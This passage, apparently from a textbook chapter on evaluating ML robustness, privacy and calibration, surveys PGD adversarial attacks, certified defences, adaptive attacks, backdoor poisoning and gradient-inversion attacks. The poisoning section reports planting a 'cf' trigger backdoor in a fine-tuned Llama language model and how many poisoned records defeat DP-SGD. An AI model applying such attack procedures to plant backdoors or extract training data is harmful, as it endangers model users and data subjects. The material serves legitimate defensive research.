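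Neither distance matches human judgement very well. The stickers that fooled the road-sign classifier changed some pixels by far more than a small L∞ limit allows, so a model could pass every test at 8/255 and still misclassify the sign.

### Projected gradient descent

No evaluator can try every allowed image, so attackers use the gradient to search. They leave the weights alone and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image to increase the loss. The simplest version takes one step of size ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many smaller steps instead, and their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the standard attack. Each update is

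x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α × sign(∇L(x_t, y))),

where y is the correct label, L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection in step 4 below.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the valid range returns to its edge.
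5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 times, then start again from another random point. The attack succeeds if any of these runs produces a wrong answer.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit is 8 levels, the step is 2 and the random start puts the pixel at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel drops to 106.

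Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of images the model originally classified correctly that the attack causes it to misclassify. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 50% robust accuracy therefore has an attack success rate of 30/80, or 37.5%.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and in many later defences they were not.

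Robust accuracy measures only the outcome of an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small clothing-image classifiers. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished more robust models from less robust ones, while the loss curves and the steadiness of the gradients looked similar even for models with quite different robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a similar measure, counting how many successive versions of an image each classifier withstood. Durgule tested only one small network design, so the results support reporting steps to failure alongside robust accuracy, but not in place of it.

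### Proofs of robustness

Robust accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because it counts only images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within ε. In privacy, attacks give the lower limit and proofs give the upper limit, because the quantity measured is leakage rather than protection.

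One kind of proof uses a model's Lipschitz constant K. If the input moves by a distance d, the model's scores move by at most K × d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the answer therefore cannot change within an L2 distance of m / (K√2), where m is the gap between the two highest scores. With scores of 3.0 and 2.3 and K = 1, the safe distance is 0.7 / 1.41, or about 0.5. The calculation requires running the model only once.

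A small K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid K, but for an ordinary network this K is usually so large that the safe distance is almost zero. Developers therefore build special networks in which no layer has a constant above 1. This rules out standard attention, a core component of language models, because its constant has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) that anyone has certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image models.

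Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.32. The system can only estimate the vote shares from samples, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error, and a certificate can take thousands of runs per image. It also covers only the voting system. A hospital that certified the vote but installed the plain classifier to save time would have no guarantee.

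*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the strongest Lipschitz-based results. On CIFAR-10, the largest model had 92.7% ordinary accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 distance of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand classes, ordinary accuracy was 57.0% and certified accuracy was 41.2% at 36/255. A model trained for a distance of 1 had a certified accuracy of only 22.4%.

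A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the model confidently classifies an image of a diseased eye as healthy, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as healthy.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so confidence in them depends on how hard people have tried to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and that were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, which stops PGD by making the gradients useless but does not remove the adversarial examples.

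If a defence rounds the colours in an image before classifying it, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot make progress. The attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, as in quantization-aware training. If a defence relies on random changes to the input, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy. They did not break adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated by PGD. They measured 47% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, close to the 46% its developers had reported.

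Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking that any evaluator can check:

- A one-step attack does better than PGD.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack much more successful.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some images, although such an attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else.

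The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers had tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so those attacks could easily fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used well-known techniques to break all thirteen newer defences they tested, even though nearly all had passed an adaptive attack by their own developers. Those developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence needs its own, so adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

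A fixed test is still useful for comparing many models without much effort. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a set of four attacks: two automatic versions of PGD, one that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses random search and needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records each model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) used its results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

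AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images against one defence, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives every real class a dummy twin. Training steers adversarial images towards the twin, which the system then translates back into the correct class. AutoAttack tries to push some other class above the true one, and the easiest candidate is the harmless twin. DAWA pushes down the true class and its twin together, which reduced the defence's measured robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%. In another of their comparisons, PGD and AutoAttack gave similar figures of 60.64% and 56.80% because both missed the same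 weakness, while the strongest version of DAWA gave 26.42%.

Attack code can have bugs too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* recommends saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defence.

### Canaries for robustness

Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, so it can hide weak points, just as average leakage can hide one exposed patient. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adapted the canaries used in privacy auditing to look for these weak points. Their main procedure on CIFAR-10 has four steps.

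1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image, estimate how far an attacker could shrink the gap between the true class and the runner-up within the limit of 8/255. Select the 500 images, or 1% of the training set, with the smallest remaining gap.
2. Replace each selected image's label with the runner-up class, and leave the image itself unchanged.
3. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries to which it now gives the planted label.
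4. Use PGD to push each of these back to its true label within 8/255. The share that returns is the recovery rate.

They compared three methods that all train on adversarial images.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries given the planted label | Recovery rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
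| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

Robust accuracy differs by less than 3 points across the methods, while the recovery rate differs by almost 27 points. Under Mądry and colleagues' method, 61% of the learned canaries had returned to their true label at half the limit. The gap between two of the methods remained when each was repeated with three seeds. The canaries hardly affected robust accuracy, which was 49.43% for Mądry and colleagues' method without them.

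Jung and Szyller interpret the gap between attack success and recovery as weakness that standard tests miss. However, an ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while recovery undoes an error that the auditor planted, on images chosen because their predictions are easy to change. The three methods also learned different shares of the planted labels, so their recovery rates are measured on different sets of canaries.

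As a control, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with a similar training image whose label they left unchanged. The model gave the runner-up label to only 23.80% of these matched images, but 99.16% of the images in that 23.80% returned to the true label, and they needed smaller changes than the canaries did. The fragile images were therefore in the data from the start, and planting canaries mainly made more of them available to test.

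The pattern was similar for certified defences. With randomized smoothing, the average certified distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance, so the guarantees held, but they were much weaker for canaries than the average suggests.

An evaluator who reuses privacy canaries to test robustness could underestimate a weakness in robustness, because canaries that expose one risk may hide another. When Jung and Szyller planted each canary ten times instead of once, a membership attack separated planted from unplanted canaries much better (its score rose from 55 to 78, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), but the recovery rate fell from 66% to 36%.

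### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can also relabel training images, which is a form of poisoning. Resistance to it is robustness at the training stage. If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, the evaluator can measure the damage as a drop in test accuracy. A backdoor needs a separate measure because it leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

Suppose the contractor in the retina project adds a small green square to 100 photographs of diseased eyes and labels them healthy. The evaluator then puts the same square on 1,000 new photographs of diseased eyes. If the model calls 950 of them healthy, the backdoor's attack success rate is 95%. The same term is used for adversarial examples, but here it means the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer. The evaluator leaves out healthy eyes, since "healthy" would be the right answer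 for them. A model trained on clean data provides a baseline. If it calls 70 of the same 1,000 photographs healthy, the error rate without a backdoor is 7%.

This measurement requires knowing the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't know. An evaluator who controls the training protocol can plant a backdoor, vary the number of poisoned records, and report how many the attacker needs. Like adversarial defences, a protocol that resists one attack, such as the green square, may fail against others, such as a faint pattern spread over the whole image or poisoned records designed to pass its data-selection rule.

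### Calibration

Reliability has no single score, so evaluators measure several things separately. One is calibration. If a model reports 90% confidence on a thousand photographs, it should be right on about 900 of them. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

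ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose half the predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have 0.6 for both. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that calls every patient healthy with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but detects no cases. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out if they fall in the same wide bin. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer predictions, so measured accuracy can differ from confidence by chance. In a bin of 25 predictions with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore use the same bins and the same number of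 test images for every protocol they compare.

Measuring calibration can also reveal side effects that don't affect accuracy. HAMP, the privacy defence that replaces a model's confidences with random ones in the same order, keeps the top answer and therefore the accuracy the same, but a doctor could no longer treat the model's confidence in an answer as the probability that it is correct.

### New conditions and old skills

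A model may be accurate and well calibrated on the ordinary test set but fail on data from elsewhere. Evaluators test for this with shifted data, which can be natural, such as photographs from another hospital, or artificial, such as the pixelated images on which D'Amour and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 copies. Artificial shifts are easy to produce and come in graded strengths, but natural ones are closer to the data the model will be used on. The mix of patients can shift as well as the images. Adel and colleagues point out that people seldom have a brain scan without a reason, so an archive of scans may contain far more ill patients than healthy ones, whereas a screening programme would scan mostly healthy people.

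The evaluator should report both the accuracy on the shifted data and the drop from the ordinary test. A model that falls from 60% to 58% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 92% to 86%, but it is much less accurate on the shifted data.

Further training can also make a model lose skills it had before. The simplest check is to rerun the old tests after each round of fine-tuning and subtract the new score from the old one. To assess how a system adapts, Adel and colleagues recommend automated regression tests, which repeat earlier checks after every change. It also helps to compare answers one by one, because average accuracy can stay the same while some patients start getting wrong answers. For example, a retina model might classify 920 of 1,000 photographs correctly before fine-tuning and 920 after it, yet get 60 wrong that it used to get right and 60 right that it used to get wrong.

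### Runs that tie on the test set

Testing on shifted data also shows how much a protocol leaves to chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a protocol underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. In the retina project, one model might learn to recognise the lesions, while another relies partly on the colour cast of the camera that the specialist clinic uses for its sickest patients. Both models might score 92% on the archive, but only the first would still work on a new camera. Nothing in the training data favours either model, and the random seed can decide which one the hospitals get.

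The remedy depends on how the runs fail. If every run loses the same amount of accuracy on the new camera, the models have consistently learned something that doesn't transfer, and the hospitals need different data or a different method. If some runs stay accurate and others become much less accurate, the protocol can already produce a good model, and the hospitals need a test to identify it. They then need fresh images to measure the chosen model, because its score on the selection test will be partly luck.

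Only repeated training runs can show how much a protocol's scores vary between seeds, and a handful of runs gives a rough estimate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value with five runs, and from 0.8 to 1.2 times with fifty. If two protocols each have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as ResNet-50 did on pixelated images, the difference between their averages over five runs each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

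## Does improving one property weaken another?

Improving one property can weaken another. The best-documented case is adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool but often makes its training records easier to identify. Researchers call it an unintended interaction when a method aimed at one risk changes another. An interaction can also reduce the second risk, as when noise added for privacy stops a backdoor.

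### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data:

min_θ E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ].

Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has done its worst to each input:

min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model, E is the average over records, δ is the attacker's change and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those of at most 8/255 per pixel value. This is a min-max problem because the attacker chooses δ to raise the loss and the developer chooses θ to lower it. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. Each training step goes as follows.

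1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise its loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

With ten PGD steps, an update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Some variants also change the loss. TRADES, for instance, adds the loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered images. Verifiable methods replace PGD with a proven upper bound on the loss over all of S.

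The developer wants the model's answer to stay the same when any image is changed slightly, but can enforce this only for the training images. Strobel and Shokri point out that this gives each training record more influence on the model, and an attacker can look for that influence.

### More robust models that leak more

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on models trained with six robust methods, three based on adversarial examples and three verifiable. Their basic attack classifies a record as a member of the training set when the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. A second attack runs PGD on the record, then checks the model's confidence on the altered copy. This works because a robust model usually withstands PGD on images it trained on, but less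 often on new ones.

The three methods based on adversarial examples were tested on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy of the better of the two attacks. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, training images | Accuracy under PGD, test images | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
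| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional (penalises large changes instead of capping them) | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

Mądry and colleagues' method and TRADES are equally robust on test images, but the attack is almost 9 percentage points less accurate against TRADES. A developer who compared only robust accuracy would have no reason to prefer TRADES.

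On Yale Face, a small set of face photographs, all six methods increased the risk. A verifiable method increased it most, raising attack accuracy from 55.9% for the ordinary model to 76.1%. This made the attack's advantage over guessing 4.5 times as large.

One of Song and colleagues' two explanations is a larger generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Under PGD, this gap is about 49 points for Mądry and colleagues' method. Attack accuracy fell to 67.2% when Song and colleagues used adversarial examples for only half of the training images. Training with a smaller perturbation limit also lowered attack accuracy, to 66.5% at 2/255 and 72.4% at 4/255.

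Their other explanation is that the robust model is more sensitive to single training records. They removed ten training images, retrained each model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, and the robust model's confidence changed more than the ordinary model's.

Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was an exception. On it, the attacks were only 50.6% to 52.7% accurate against the three verifiable methods, compared with 57.1% against the ordinary model. These robust models classified only 75% to 90% of their training data correctly. To test whether this poor fit explained the low leakage, Song and colleagues trained a model with one of the verifiable methods on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit. Attack accuracy was then as high as 78.5%, compared with 71.5% for ordinary training.

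### When robustness does not cost privacy

Song and colleagues reported average attack accuracy, which can hide the most exposed records. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found that several older attacks were worse at identifying high-risk training records than low-risk ones. They repeated the comparison with LiRA and confirmed that adversarial training leaks more than ordinary training. But among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not necessarily leak more, so Song and colleagues' results for different limits are not a general rule.

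Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that in a simple problem adversarial training can either increase or decrease the risk. Each record is a list of numbers that average μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier has to learn only the sign of each weight. The gap between test loss and training loss, which a membership attacker can exploit, is proportional to

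- e^(−nμ²/2σ²) for ordinary training, and
- e^(−n(ε−μ)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(ε+μ)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²) for adversarial training,

where n is the number of training records and ε is the attacker's limit. The constant of proportionality is the same for both. With μ = σ = 1 and four records, the first expression is 0.14. The second is 0.48 for ε = 0.5 and almost zero for ε = 2. Adversarial training reduces the size of each average by ε before taking its sign. At ε = 0.5, a smaller fluctuation is enough to flip the sign, so individual records matter more.

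The favourable case, ε = 2, is less useful than it looks, because a change of that size turns a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is the wrong name for such a record. But robust models also leaked less in an experiment with a realistic perturbation limit of 8/255, when the training set had only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images. With more data, the ordinary model's leakage fell faster, and the robust model ended up leaking more.

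The length of training may also matter. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) examines robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through training, soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate. The paper attributes this to the model memorising labels that allow no uncertainty. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also connects memorisation to the extra privacy leakage. It describes a method by Luo and Li that reduces the influence of highly memorised records while keeping the model robust and accurate.

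Nobody has shown that a robust classifier must leak more information about its training data. Strobel and Shokri leave open the possibility of a method that is robust, accurate and private, although a trade-off has been proved for distributed learning.

### Overfitting and memorization as common causes

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, propose a way to predict interactions before anyone measures them. They conjecture that most interactions have two underlying causes, overfitting and memorization. They measure overfitting as the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. Memorization concerns a single record (x, y) in a training set D:

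mem(x) = P[f(x) = y when f ← A(D)] − P[f(x) = y when f ← A(D without x)].

A record's memorization score is the chance that protocol A produces a model that labels the record correctly after training on it, minus the same chance when the record is left out. If 90 of 100 models label a blurred retina photograph correctly after training on it, but only 30 of 100 do so without it, its score is 0.6. A sharp photograph that every model labels correctly either way scores 0. A model can memorize a few unusual records without overfitting much, because they hardly affect its average accuracy.

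Overfitting depends on the size of the training set and the model's capacity, which is roughly its number of parameters. Memorization also depends on capacity, as well as on the number of rare classes, the number of input attributes, and whether the model relies on features that still work when conditions change. Three other factors depend on the training algorithm: the smoothness of the loss, the distance of training records from the decision boundary, and how much the model's outputs differ between groups, such as members and non-members.

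To predict an interaction, Duddu and colleagues list the factors that a defence and a risk have in common. If a factor rises with both or falls with both, the defence should increase the risk. If it rises with one and falls with the other, the defence should reduce the risk. Their entries for adversarial training and membership inference give this result:

| Factor | More effective adversarial training goes with | Higher membership risk goes with | Predicted risk |
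|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Larger | Smaller | Falls |
| Rare classes | Fewer | More | Falls |
| Reliance on stable features | More | Less | Falls |
| Distance of training records from the boundary | Greater | Smaller | Falls |
| Difference in outputs between members and non-members | Greater | Greater | Rises |
| Model capacity | Greater | Greater | Rises |

Four of the six factors predict a lower risk, but the measured risk usually rises. When factors conflict, the guideline lets an expert choose the dominant one. Adversarial training does not change the training set, its rare classes or the model's capacity, so these factors matter less. Among the others, Duddu and colleagues give priority to the difference in outputs, because membership attacks exploit it directly. This choice is reasonable and correctly predicts the rise in risk, but it is easier to make for someone who already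 knows the result.

A fairer test is to predict interactions that nobody has measured. Duddu and colleagues tried two, chosen because they already had the code.

Their first prediction was that training for group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's outputs. Fairness training makes the outputs for different groups more alike, and reconstruction relies on differences between them. They tested this with a model that used census records with ten attributes to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, averaged over ten runs, but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. As they also predicted, the benefit disappeared with 20 or 30 attributes, when reconstruction was already difficult.

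Their second prediction was that explanations of a model's answers would help an attacker infer general facts about the training data. The attacker had to tell from the explanations alone whether women made up 50% or 10% of the records. Depending on the type of explanation, accuracy was 65% to 81% when the model used 15 attributes and 50% to 60% when it used 35. They had expected this decline, but attacks on their largest model, which used all 42 attributes, were 70% to 74% accurate. The experiment shows that explanations leak this information, but not that they leak more than the model's ordinary answers, because the comparison was with random guessing.

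Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their factors are correlations and may not be causes. The framework is most useful for deciding which interactions to measure first.

### Backdoors and private training

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025, revised 2026) presents a software library for making these measurements. The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Its attacks, defences and metrics share a common format, so an evaluator can train a model with a defence against one risk and then test it with an attack that exploits another.

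Strobel and Shokri argued that privacy and resistance to poisoning should go well together, since both require a model that changes little when its training data changes. In one experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD also protects against backdoors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. As a trigger, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences the attacker's chosen label. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate over five runs.

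| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated the backdoor at 67 poisoned records but barely weakened it at 3,367. An evaluator who tested only one of these amounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. ε made little difference to the attack, but accuracy fell by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

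Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by group privacy, which also weakens VaultGemma's guarantee for repeated documents. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. Suppose an unpoisoned model has a 1% chance of giving the attacker's label. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, the upper bound on that chance with five poisoned records is 1% multiplied by e^5, or about 148. This exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that always succeeds.

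Group privacy therefore explains why protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but not why it was still so strong at 67 records. DP-SGD's clipping and noise explain that better. Clipping limits how much each poisoned record can change the weights, and the noise can hide the combined effect of a few dozen records. The noise stays the same when 3,367 records change the weights in the same direction, so it no longer hides their combined effect.

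ONION, a defence designed for backdoors, deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. It kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% however many records carried the trigger. DP-SGD did better than ONION when 67 records carried the trigger, but far worse when 3,367 did. The trigger, "cf", is easy to spot, so ONION might do worse against one that reads naturally.

Other studies of DP-SGD and poisoning disagree. Waheed and colleagues cite one study that found private models more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, at values of ε too large to guarantee privacy. Those studies used simple models or small networks.

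### Unclear and mixed results

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. The framework had no settled answer for this case. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. On face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one training limit but fell to 67.8% at a larger one, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 points. Accuracy for sex fell slightly.

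The face models were also a poor test, because adversarial training had barely worked on them. At the limit where the figure for race was highest, the defended model classified only 33% of altered images correctly. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether adversarial training affects attribute inference.

In language models too, a defence against one risk often increases or decreases others. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines 18 cases in which a defence had reduced its target risk, and measures the changes in other risks. Of 97 comparisons, 79 showed a statistically significant change, when chance alone would produce about five. The other risk increased in 42 of these and decreased in 37.

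Defences with the same purpose can have opposite side effects. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and Safe Unlearning are both methods for making a model's answers safer. In the same model, DPO reduced one measure of privacy risk by 33.5%, while Safe Unlearning more than tripled it. An evaluator therefore can't infer a defence's side effects from its purpose.

### Does private training make models easier to fool?

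Studies of DP-SGD and adversarial robustness have reached opposite conclusions. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek et al., 2020) used five measures, including PGD and accuracy on corrupted images, and found that private models could be less robust than ordinary ones, although the conflict disappeared when the gradient noise was large. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) found that private models could be as robust as ordinary ones or more so.

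Much of the disagreement comes from the training settings. Bu and Zhang report that the clipping threshold and learning rate affect robustness more than the privacy budget does, and that the settings with the best accuracy differ from those with the best robustness. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) summarises the robust settings as smaller clipping thresholds and learning rates. A developer who tunes DP-SGD for accuracy, as most do, may get a model that is much less robust than an ordinary one. When Bu and Zhang removed the noise and kept the clipping, the models had no privacy guarantee but were still at least comparable to ordinary ones in robustness, so the robustness did not depend on privacy.

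Boenisch and colleagues (2021) show in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* that gradient masking can make a private model seem robust. They checked for this with transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on one model and try them on another. Examples built on ordinary models fooled private models more often than the reverse. If a private model has been tested only with attacks on its own gradients, the evidence that it is robust is therefore weak.

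Theories disagree as well, partly because they describe different models. Bu and Zhang's analysis of linear classifiers suggests that a private classifier may be the most robust one possible. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small convolutional network and find the opposite. In their account, the noise added for privacy moves the weights in random directions unrelated to the correct answer, and an attacker can alter an image along those directions. The extra error grows in proportion to √T × d × σ, where T is the number of training steps, d the dimension of the input and σ the noise in each step.

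Starting from a model trained on public data is a common way to improve private training, but Xu and Chen show that it helps less when the public and private data have different features. The retina project starts from a model trained on everyday pictures, so its developers shouldn't assume that this starting point removes the side effects of DP-SGD.

Defences without a privacy guarantee can have the same problem. Model inversion attacks reconstruct images that resemble a class in the training data, such as one person's face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compares three general defences against these attacks and finds that the less a model leaks, the worse its accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same trade-off in defences that block the attacker's gradients, which the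 earlier paper had predicted would escape it. The relationship became clearer with attacks adapted to each defence, because weaker attacks had made some defences look more private than they were.

### Private training and calibration

There is more agreement that DP-SGD harms calibration. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found miscalibration across a wide range of image and language tasks, and identified clipping each record's gradient as a major cause. A likely reason is that records the model gets confidently wrong produce large gradients, and clipping shrinks the corrections that would make it less confident. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) also attributes the problem to the noise that DP-SGD adds.

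The size of the measured harm depends on the task. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports results for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, at three privacy settings. Under DP-SGD, the expected calibration error was 3.42%, 2.68% and 2.28%, while accuracy was 94.0%, 96.5% and 97.5%. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, which was only 2.5% in the last setting, so a harder task leaves room for much larger calibration errors. Changing the private optimiser made little difference on MNIST. In the last setting, the best variant had a calibration error of 1.98%, compared with 2.28% for DP-SGD.

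Correcting the confidences after training works better. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 98%, and with T = 2 it falls to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. Zhang and colleagues also used DP-SGD to fit temperature scaling and a similar method, Platt scaling, because the fitting uses private records. Across seven tasks, these private versions reduced calibration error by an average factor of 3.1, with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

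## Does compressing gradients protect the training data?

Gradient compression hides training data fairly well from attackers who ignore the compression, but much less well from those who account for it. Developers compress gradients to save bandwidth, but some researchers have also proposed compression as a defence because it discards information about the data.

In distributed training, each machine uses a batch of its own records to compute a gradient, which has one number for every weight in the model, and sends it to a server. In federated learning, a machine often takes several steps on its own data first and sends the total change in its weights, which researchers also call a gradient. In the retina project, the server's operator sees these updates and knows the weights each hospital started from.

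### Recovering an image from its gradient

The gradient of a single neuron can be enough to reconstruct an image. Suppose the neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a bias, and the slope of the loss with respect to its output is 0.1. For an image with pixels 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the gradient is 0.02, 0.09 and 0.05 for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the image exactly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this linear layer leakage in *ARES*. It recovers only the layer's direct input, and only when exactly one record in the batch activates the neuron.

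For other networks, attackers usually have to search for the image. This is the usual form of gradient inversion, and it works as follows.

1. Work out the label of the image, which the gradient often reveals.
2. Start from a random dummy image x′ and compute the gradient g′ that it would produce in the current model.
3. Compare g′ with the observed gradient g, using the loss 1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + λ × TV(x′).
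4. Adjust the pixels of x′ to lower this loss, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

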